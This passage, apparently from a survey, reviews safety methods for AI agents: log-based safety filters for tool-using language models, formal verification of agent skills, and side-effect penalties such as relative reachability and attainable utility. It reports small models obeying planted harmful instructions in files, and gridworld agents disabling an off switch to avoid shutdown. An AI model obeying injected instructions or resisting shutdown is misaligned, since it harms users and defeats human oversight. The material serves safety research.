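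Baheri and Wei begin by permitting every action, then forbid one action in one state at a time until the certified risk falls within the budget. They weight each action by how often a policy pursuing the task would use it. Actions that the task never requires have weights near zero, so the program tends to forbid them first. Minimising the number of forbidden actions instead would often trap the agent at the start, because that takes the fewest removals. The program also avoids removals that would cut the agent off from its goal, unless no other removal reduces the risk. It doesn't guarantee the best possible filter.

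The first test of the method used a 7×7 grid where the true probabilities were known. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one within 16 steps. The nine central squares are unsafe, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a filter, the worst controller is almost certain to enter the unsafe block. From 12,000 logged episodes and with a risk budget of 0.10, the program built a filter with a certified risk of 0.072. Its exact worst-case risk was 0.009. An adversarial controller playing the worst permitted policy entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, close to the exact figure.

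The certificate was therefore correct but eight times too high. More data narrows the gap. For the same filter, the certified risk was 0.189 with 3,000 logged episodes and 0.023 with 120,000. Discarding surplus data also made the filter more restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of the available state–action pairs, compared with 25.5% if the program could have used every logged result.

One correct certificate could be luck, so Baheri and Wei repeated the whole procedure on 100 fresh sets of logs with 2,500 episodes each and another 100 with 12,000 each. The true worst-case risk was below both the certificate and the budget every time. Its average rose from 0.002 with the smaller sets to 0.008 with the larger ones, because the tighter estimates from more data let the program forbid less.

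### A hazard that never appears in the logs

The second test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to make an authorised change in production after getting confirmation. The agent could cause harm by giving itself write access before the confirmation and then using it, or by making a destructive call elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs and tested each with 200 random seeds.

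| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial controller | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid any pair seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0 | 80.2% |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Certify only the agent that produced the logs | 0, for that agent | 1 | 0% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Robust filter | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

The filter that treated the estimates as exact gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certified the system as perfectly safe. The adversarial controller then caused harm every time. The robust filter assumed the worst case for anything it had no data on. It blocked only the unfamiliar calls that could lead to harm, about four of the 96 available pairs. The count rule was just as safe, but it also blocked unfamiliar calls that could not lead to harm.

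The scripted agent succeeded 99% of the time behind all five filters, including the one that forbade four-fifths of the pairs, because it attempted only what it had already done in the logs. A crude filter would hinder a controller that approached the task differently, as a newly installed language model probably would.

The robust filter's success depended on the logs and on an accurate list of what each tool call could do. Baheri and Wei built both environments themselves, which made such a list much easier to write than it would be for an agent on the internet.

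### Language models behind the filter

Baheri and Wei then tested the filter on live language models without refitting it. They used three open-weight Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model ran at two randomness settings, which made seven controllers including the scripted agent. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them the agent read a file containing a planted instruction to do something harmful.

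Without the filter, the proportion of unsafe episodes ranged from zero for the scripted agent to 84.7% for the worst model. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. At 95% confidence, each controller's rate of harm is below 2%, and their average is below 0.29%. The adversarial controller in the previous test is arguably stronger evidence because, unlike these small models, it searched for the worst permitted behaviour.

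The filter's effect on usefulness varied by model. With randomness turned off, the 7-billion-parameter model was unsafe only when it encountered a planted instruction, which it followed in 31 of the 39 cases. The filter stopped all 31, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the filter. This model tended to request write access before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked that call and the software prompted the model for another, it went back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

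In every run, the smallest model began with the same forbidden call and halted without completing the task. Baheri and Wei conclude that a filter cannot make a model competent.

### What to do with a blocked call

The 3-billion-parameter model improved only because a blocked call didn't end the episode. In this test, the software let the model try again and halted it after four blocked calls in a row. The theorem also covers immediate halting, since it restricts only the calls that the agent executes. Blocked calls don't count towards the horizon.

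*MENTOR* (2026), another filter for tool-using agents, sends the agent advice along with the refusal. Small open-weight models may fail to follow the advice, so *MENTOR* also has a version that alters the probabilities of the model's next words as the model writes a tool call, steering it away from forbidden ones.

Halting an agent is usually safer than prompting it again, but it gets less done. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in simulated household tasks, where an agent might leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its monitor estimates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt cut unsafe behaviour by 65.4% and preserved 80.4% of task completion. A strict version that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

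ProbGuard also reduces the situation to yes-or-no facts and learns from logs. However, it learns a single model of the agent and its environment, so its estimates describe the agent that produced the logs. An agent that behaves differently would need new estimates. Probabilistic methods of either kind are still rare for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, included only one study of probabilistic safety, the ProbGuard study.

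### Why a safe filter blocks some safe agents

More logs would eliminate the over-blocking that comes from limited data, but some would remain even if the designer knew every probability exactly. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this with a five-state model in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

Their example also applies to a file server. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two production folders, A or B, with equal probability. In each folder, the agent can either make a safe backup or delete the database, and the risk budget is 0.5. An agent that would delete the database only in A, or only in B, has a risk of 0.5, which is within the budget. An agent that would delete it in whichever folder it reaches has a risk of 1, which exceeds the budget.

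Suppose the agent arrives in A and tries to delete. The filter has no information about what the agent would have done in B, because the agent never went there. If the filter allows deletion in both folders, the most dangerous agent exceeds the budget. If it blocks deletion in either folder, it interferes with an agent that was already within the budget. So no filter can keep every agent within the budget without interfering with some that were already within it.

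Heck and colleagues show that this problem can arise for any risk budget strictly between 0 and 1. It disappears at a budget of 0, because the filter can block every action that might lead to harm and allow the rest. But where almost every action has some tiny risk, the filter would then block almost all of them.

The designer therefore has to choose which way to err. An optimistic filter, as Heck and colleagues call it, assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on the paths it didn't take. It never blocks an agent that is within the budget, but it lets some agents exceed the budget. A pessimistic filter assumes the worst about those other paths, so it keeps every agent within the budget, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a filter with zero tolerance would. Some safe filters between these extremes can't allow any more agents without becoming unsafe. In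 the example, one allows deletion in A but not in B, and another does the reverse. Neither is better in general, so the choice depends on what the agent needs to do.

Baheri and Wei's filter must keep every controller within the budget, so it has this drawback too. Erring in this direction seems right for an untrusted agent.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove that their filter is safe and also admits every safe policy. This is possible despite the impossibility result because their agent has to declare in advance how it will divide its risk budget among the possible outcomes, which gives the filter the missing information about what the agent would do elsewhere. In the two-folder example, the agent might assign all the risk to A and none to B, and the filter would then enforce that division.

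That arrangement is better suited to an agent trained to make such declarations than to a language model that only replies with tool calls. It also needs a simulator that can sample every action in every state, whereas Baheri and Wei use only the data in their logs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the same danger in trusting estimates. In their tests with small and moderate samples, filters that treated estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required level of safety, while the robust ones met it. With very small samples, it was sometimes impossible to build a robust filter that met the requirement.

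All these results assume that the filter knows which state the agent is in. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. Software can check exactly whether the day's payments to someone have exceeded a cap. But deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, and a classifier will sometimes get it wrong. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless emails, and no wrapper that uses the same information can avoid that trade-off. As with HALT, blocking everything may satisfy the statistical guarantee.

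Filters of this type can't enforce every rule. Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the filter can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. It can't reverse the payment later, and blocking it would also stop an agent that was going to confirm.

Ray also points out that blocking changes what an agent proposes next, so logs from an unfiltered agent may not be enough to predict how useful it will be behind a filter. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate was 3.3% without the filter, which gave little reason to expect 38.7% with one. Baheri and Wei's risk bound avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on assumptions about what the agent will propose, but predictions of how much work the agent will get done are still subject to it.

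### Checking every sequence of calls up to a limit

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) also allows for any behaviour by the language model but uses no probabilities. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, with a manifest that declares which capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to a website. Metere aims to prove that an agent using a skill stays within the skill's manifest.

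The proof has three parts. A program reads the scripts without running them and over-approximates their possible effects. The interface between the language model and its tools rejects any call that needs an undeclared capability. A solver then treats the language model as an adversary and looks for any sequence of up to K calls that changes the world without a matching approved entry in the audit log. If it finds none, no such sequence exists in the formal model of the system. The runtime, which is the software that executes the calls, also compares changes with the audit log after K calls, typically about 100. Longer sessions depend on this check.

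Metere's worked example is a skill that fetches web pages and summarises them. The first part of the check found that its script also wrote files to a cache, which the manifest didn't mention. After the operator added that capability to the manifest, the solver ran for a few seconds and found no violation within 100 calls. The published software replaces the solver with a simpler program that tries every sequence of calls. Metere considers this practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, or about 214 million sequences. For the example's three capabilities and 100 calls, the program would have to try about 10^60.

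The proof gives a definite yes or no and requires no logs. But it only covers whether actions are permitted, and a permitted action can still be disastrous. A manifest for the file server that declared the delete capability would pass, even though the worst-case probability of reaching a state where the database is deleted is 1. Once a skill has passed, the runtime stops requiring human approval for the irreversible calls that its manifest declares, so whoever approves the manifest is also approving any deletion in advance. The proof also assumes that the runtime works correctly, and it doesn't cover secrets that the model reveals in an ordinary message, since that involves no tool call.

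Metere chose not to use probabilities because they would require a faithful statistical model of the language model, which companies that keep their weights closed don't provide. Baheri and Wei avoid needing such a model by estimating only how the environment responds and assuming the worst case for the language model's behavior.

### Verifying one model's choices

The opposite approach is to examine how a particular language model behaves. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts with a Markov decision process whose probabilities are known. A program describes the current state to the language model in words, asks for an action, and records the states that action could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the exact probability that the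 language model reaches an unsafe state.

Unlike the worst-case calculation, this one takes an agent's caution into account. On the original file server, a model that always chose the scratch folder would score 0 instead of 1. But the model's choice must depend only on the current state, which rules out agents that act on their whole transcript. The model must also always make the same choice in a given state, which Gross and colleagues ensure by fixing its random seed.

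The result is also specific to one model. In a simulated taxi that has to reach a petrol station, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters never ran out of fuel, while the closely related Gemma 3n always did. An operator who switched from one to the other would have to query the new model in every state it reaches and run the checker again. The process took seconds in most cases, but a small DeepSeek model that reasons at length before answering needed more than four hours on a grid of sixteen squares and hit the five-hour time limit on a simplified stock market.

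That grid was a frozen lake that the agent has to cross from one corner to the other without falling into a hole, and it often slips sideways. Four of the five language models fell in with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained agent. The fifth, from Mistral, had a probability of exactly 0, but it visited only four states. Any route across the lake passes through at least seven squares, so this model avoided the holes without ever reaching the other side.

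## Penalising an agent for making states unreachable

The methods described so far mostly start from a list of unsafe states. For a file server with one database, the list is short. But a robot carrying a box across a living room could break a vase, gouge the floor or let the cat out, and nobody can list everything else that might go wrong. Some researchers therefore drop the list and penalise the agent for making states unreachable in general. Breaking a vase, for example, makes every state in which it is whole unreachable.

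In *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of this work, Krakovna (2018) defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that the agent's objective doesn't require. Breaking a vase while crossing a room is a side effect if the robot could have gone round it, but breaking eggs to make an omelette isn't, because the task requires it. A good penalty should deter the robot from breaking the vase without stopping it from making the omelette.

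### Keeping the starting state reachable

An earlier approach required only that the agent be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) restricts an agent that learns by trial and error to policies that preserve this ability, and tests the restriction on a Martian terrain problem. Standard exploration methods assumed that an agent could eventually get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake temporary. Most physical systems would break long before an agent using them had finished exploring.

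A strict rule against irreversible actions forbids breaking eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. If the rule is turned into a penalty, the first irreversible action incurs all of it, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid a second. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect". The penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that, in a cooking task, breaking an egg incurs the same penalty as setting the kitchen on fire.

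### Measuring how much an action closes off

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which they revised in 2019, proposed a penalty that depends on how many states an action closes off. It starts from a graded measure of how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the maximum, over policies, of the expected value of γ^N,

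where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can certainly reach y in three steps, R(x; y) is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it can never reach y, R(x; y) is 0. There is no horizon k here, but distant states count for less. With γ set to 1, the undiscounted case, R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

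The older penalty, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, is 1 − R(s; b), where s is the current state and b is the baseline, the state used for comparison. Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(s; b) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

For each state x, this measures how much harder x has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. The maximum with 0 prevents states that have become easier to reach from offsetting those that have become harder to reach. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β sets how strongly the agent is penalised. A large enough reward can therefore still outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs.

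The thirteen-state file server shows the difference between the two penalties. The table uses undiscounted reachability, with the start S as the baseline.

| First move | States still reachable | States lost | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in S | 13 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Move to L (scratch folder) | 9 | S, R, R1, R2 | 1 | 4/13 = 0.31 |
| Move to R (production folder) | 3 | S, L, L1 to L8 | 1 | 10/13 = 0.77 |

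With γ = 0.9, the relative reachability penalties fall slightly, to 0.27 and 0.64.

After the second move, the penalty fails to distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones. No action in this model can be undone, so the agent can reach only the state it is in, and the penalty is 12/13, or 0.92, whether it has written a harmless file, made a backup or deleted the database. If the model lets the agent remove a backup and return to R, the penalty after a backup falls to 0.77, but the penalty after a deletion is still 0.92. The designer therefore no longer needs a list of bad states, but does need an accurate model of what the agent can undo.

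The penalty also grows more slowly than the damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four states because each vase is either whole or broken. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second raises the penalty to 0.75. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would still add 0.5, but breaking the seventh would add less than 0.01. The "what the hell effect", in which an agent that has already done damage has little reason to avoid doing more, is therefore weaker than before but still present.

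### Three baselines and their faults

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines in gridworlds, which are small boards of squares that a simulated agent moves around.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works when the agent is the only thing that changes its surroundings. In the sushi gridworld, however, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner, who eats it when it reaches the end. Eating is irreversible, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

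The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break unless the agent rescues it, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. A rescued vase is a departure from the baseline, in which the vase breaks. The agent can lift the vase off, collect the reward and then put it back on the belt to reduce its penalty, which is called offsetting.

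The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each change then counts only once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by reversing the rescue later. But a simple comparison of these states misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing.

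Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating what would happen, from both the current state and the baseline, if the agent did nothing from then on. They compare reachability along the two paths, giving later steps less weight. The vase breaks only on the path from the current state, so the agent is penalised as soon as it lets go of the vase.

### What happened in the gridworlds

The experiments used tabular Q-learning, a basic method in which the agent learns a separate value for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. A third gridworld puts a box between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. After either route, the agent and the box can't both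 return to where they started.

In a fourth test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached the goal. The table shows which agents behaved as intended.

| Gridworld | Penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sushi | Relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
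| Vase | Unreachability | Pass | Fails if discounted | Pass |
| Vase | Relative reachability | Pass | Fails if discounted | Pass |
| Box | Unreachability | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Box | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Off switch | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Not run |
| Off switch | Relative reachability | Pass | Fail | Not run |

Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and has no influence. The undiscounted penalties passed the vase test with the inaction baseline because the agent can put the vase back, so lifting it off the belt incurs no penalty and leaves nothing to offset. Krakovna and colleagues also tested attainable utility, which compares the rewards an agent could obtain instead of the states it could reach,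 and got broadly similar results.

The off-switch result is the most worrying one for AI safety. It probably arises because the inaction baseline compares the agent with one that has been switched off and can reach very few states. Disabling the switch makes more states reachable, and the penalty counts only losses. With a variant that penalised gains as well as losses, the agent left the switch alone, but the variant failed the vase test with the same baseline. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising gains can discourage the agent from making improvements. None of the penalties passed all four tests, although those with the stepwise baseline were tested on only three.

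These experiments are better evidence about faults in penalties than about their benefits. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, because the designers built those two to catch bad incentives that a penalty might introduce. The box gridworld was the only one where a penalty prevented a side effect that the agent would otherwise have caused.

The experimenters also tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a score of the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Someone deploying a real agent wouldn't have that score, and if they did, they could reward the agent for it directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight in a related penalty with one that adjusts during use, to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations.

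### Protecting options instead of restricting them

Verification restricts which states an agent can reach. Relative reachability uses much the same calculation for nearly the opposite purpose, penalising the agent for making states unreachable.

The two methods rate the first move on the file server differently. Moving from S to the scratch folder cuts the worst-case reach probability at horizon 2 from 1 to 0, which makes it the best available move for a verifier. Under relative reachability, the same move carries a penalty of 0.31, partly because the agent can no longer delete the database. Waiting in S carries no penalty, even though the agent can still delete the database in two steps.

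The penalty also discourages actions without blocking them. An agent that expects enough reward from deleting the database will still delete it, whereas a filter blocks the deletion whatever the reward. The penalty affects only agents that are trained or programmed to take it into account, so it offers no protection against an untrusted model. However, it does offer some protection against harms that nobody thought to list.

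Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, since people care about some far more than others. A designer could give the deleted database a weight of zero, so that the agent is not penalised for making it unreachable. But somebody has to supply the weights, perhaps through human feedback, which brings back some of the work the penalty was meant to avoid.

Researchers dispute how much of this work is avoidable. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), discusses a car approaching a pedestrian. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on low-impact AI, argued that a penalty must incorporate some knowledge of meaning, because killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off is fine. Krakovna replied that killing the pedestrian closes off more options, so counting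 options can distinguish the two. She agreed that penalties were unlikely to work without any such knowledge, and thought agents might learn it from observing the world. The slow growth of the penalty for broken vases gives some support to Armstrong, because the number of states lost can be a poor guide to how much people mind the loss.

### Problems that remained

The stepwise baseline has a fault that simulating the future doesn't fix. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the baseline includes a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it, even though its owner would want this kind of offsetting.

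In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to the inaction baseline and preventing harmful offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. An agent that put the vase back on the belt would then lose its reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans raised three objections in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem.

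Doing nothing can be dangerous. In the original paper's example, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no additional states unreachable, so the agent receives no penalty for it. A better default would be to keep following the road, but then the designer has to define a sensible default for every task.

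Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes almost everything. For example, a robot that crosses a field may alter the weather. The agent never moves if β is high, but a low β may not deter it from causing serious damage.

Computing the penalty is also hard. The exact version needs the reachability of every state from every other, which means 169 pairs on the thirteen-state server but about ten billion if the scratch folder has 100,000 possible arrangements. The experiments also relied on a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states instead of every state, and their 2020 paper tried a similar method, which rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out a sample of possible future tasks. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives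 as relative reachability. On a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the penalty.

### Labelling tool calls by whether they can be undone

Language-model agents usually have no list of states to average over. In 2026, several groups instead considered the irreversibility of individual tool calls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sets out the usual categories. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action doesn't, but some follow-up action leaves the world in an acceptable state. An irreversible action has no practical remedy.

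Waghmare and Sufi (2026) turn this into a five-level scale in *Can You Undo It?*, which cites relative reachability as a precedent. They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
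| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible, as after a disclosure | Never act alone |

The labels are much easier to compute than relative reachability, but like the old unreachability penalty, they don't measure how much damage an action does. For example, permanently deleting one file and permanently deleting a database both get the label R4.

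The labels are also difficult to assign reliably. Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the original labels, 67 were higher and six were lower. Many of the disagreements depended on unstated assumptions, such as who might already have seen a change.

Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see which calls a gate based on the labels would have paused. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have paused all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule requiring approval before any action that writes data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have needed only nine more approvals than that rule. However, it paused the eleven additional actions only because it treated web requests as possible information leaks. When the replay treated web requests as ordinary reads,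 the gate also paused 18.

Their tests of undo procedures are more informative. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy to reverse the agent's edit erased the colleague's work every time. This is another case of the sushi problem, in which returning to the starting state also undoes changes that other people wanted. Merging the versions instead removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. In another test, the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a version-control program, restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge.

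Blocking every action that lacks a good inverse can make an agent worse at its task. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks up a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one, scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the proposed call if the score is below 0.8. The gate was tested with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, but five did worse in the shop, where the gate often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted. In a separate test on the airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change raised average reward by 0.087, while the full system raised it by 0.080. The evidence so far doesn't show that looking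 for an inverse is better than blocking nearly every change.

Another option is to train the model to respect the labels. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on office tasks in which it had to ask before any destructive call. They then tested it on 547 shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools. The untrained model made seven destructive calls without confirmation, such as paying for an order. The trained model made 24, and a version trained with the labels written into the tool descriptions made 19. The model had apparently learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools.

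Even a correct label only describes what somebody could undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do recover when something goes wrong. In its main test, a tool call succeeds but the confirmation is lost, so the agent can't tell whether, for example, it has already charged a customer. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. When agents simply retried the call, they duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Three of the tools had servers that could recognise and ignore a repeated request. With those tools, agents that attached an identifying key to each request recovered every time and never duplicated an action.

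## Measuring what an agent could achieve instead of where it could go

Relative reachability counts every state equally unless someone supplies weights, so losing access to a state with a renamed file is penalized as much as losing access to every customer record. Alexander Turner and several co-authors proposed judging a state by how well an agent could achieve one or many goals from it.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot whose designers have specified its reward slightly wrongly. The designers can correct the reward with little lost if the robot goes to the wrong place, but the correction comes too late if it has already broken an expensive machine. The robot should therefore stay able to do well by the correct reward function, even though nobody has written that function down yet.

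Their method for preserving an unknown ability relies on the everyday observation that the abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders the production of everything that requires it. So an agent that stays able to pursue a few arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the correct one, even if the correct one isn't among them. This is a claim about environments, so it needs testing.

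### The attainable utility penalty

The attainable utility of a state is the most reward an agent could obtain from it under a given reward function, with later rewards discounted. The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, which serve only to measure the agent's abilities. Write Q_i(s, a) for the most reward the agent could obtain under auxiliary function i if it first took action a in state s. The penalty is

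Penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all i, of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, wait)|.

For each auxiliary goal, this measures how much better or worse placed the agent would be after taking the action than after doing nothing for one step. The agent then learns from the reward

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, wait), so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a thousand makes no difference. Turner and colleagues call the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP.

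Suppose the file server has one auxiliary reward, which pays 1 for every step spent in R1 (the state with a backup), and the discount is 0.9. An agent in R1 can wait there for ever and earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. R is one step away, so its attainable utility is 9, and that of S is 8.1. The three actions at S have these values:

- Waiting leaves the agent in S one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.
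- Moving to L is worth 0, because the agent can't get from there to R1.
- Moving to R is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

The penalty is therefore 7.29 for moving to the scratch folder and 0.81 for moving to the production folder. Relative reachability reverses this order, with penalties of 0.31 for the scratch folder and 0.77 for the production folder. Other auxiliary rewards give different results, shown here before division by the scale.

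| Auxiliary reward | S to L | S to R | R to R1 (back up) | R to R2 (delete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in R1 | 7.29 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 8.10 |
| 1 per step in R2 | 7.29 | 0.81 | 8.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 per step in L1 | 0.81 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate reward for each of the 13 states | 39.06 | 77.94 | 18.00 | 18.00 |

The agent is reluctant to delete the database if its designer happens to reward R1, and reluctant to back it up if the designer rewards R2. With a separate reward for each state, the penalty is again larger for the production folder as a first move, and it no longer distinguishes a backup from a deletion. This set of rewards comes close to relative reachability, which Turner and colleagues treat as a special case of their method. In this small model, only the choice of auxiliary rewards can protect the database in particular.

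The penalty automatically reflects whether an agent can undo an action. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove a bound for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. If an agent can with certainty get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. With a discount of 0.9, attainable utilities range from 0 to 10. An action that takes one step to undo changes any attainable utility by at most 1, while an irreversible action can change it by up to 10.

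### Why the penalty counts gains

AUP penalises an agent for becoming either more or less able to pursue an auxiliary goal. It penalises gains because an agent that avoids being shut down gains abilities instead of losing them, so a penalty on losses alone, such as relative reachability, does not deter it.

Counting gains only partly solves the problem, because the penalty compares an action with just one step of waiting. Suppose a switch will turn the agent off unless the agent disables it within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent waited one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately seems to gain very little and the penalty is 1. With a discount of 0.996, comparing the action with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. Turner and colleagues fix this by simulating several steps of inaction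 after both the action and the wait, as Krakovna and colleagues did for the falling vase. This requires a model of the environment.

### Results in five gridworlds

The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. Options, Correction and Offset closely resemble the box, off-switch and vase tests of relative reachability. In Damage, the agent should avoid bumping into a pacing person, and in Interference it should avoid stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

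Each agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters subtracted 2 points from its score, a penalty the agent did not observe. They also changed one feature of AUP at a time to find out which features mattered.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
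| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The full version passed all five tests, but it planned with a perfect model of its gridworld. Without a model, the version that learned by trial and error could not simulate doing nothing, so it disabled the off switch.

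Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's better results to its stepwise baseline and its penalty for gains, and they expect that relative reachability would also pass every test with those two changes. The table is therefore limited evidence for attainable utility itself. The advantage they claim for that measure is mainly scale, since AUP needs only one set of action values for each auxiliary reward instead of a value for every pair of states.

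The more surprising result is that five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough. If the abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, the experimenters would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't get the box stuck". The result is decent evidence for the everyday observation behind the method, at least in worlds with a few dozen states.

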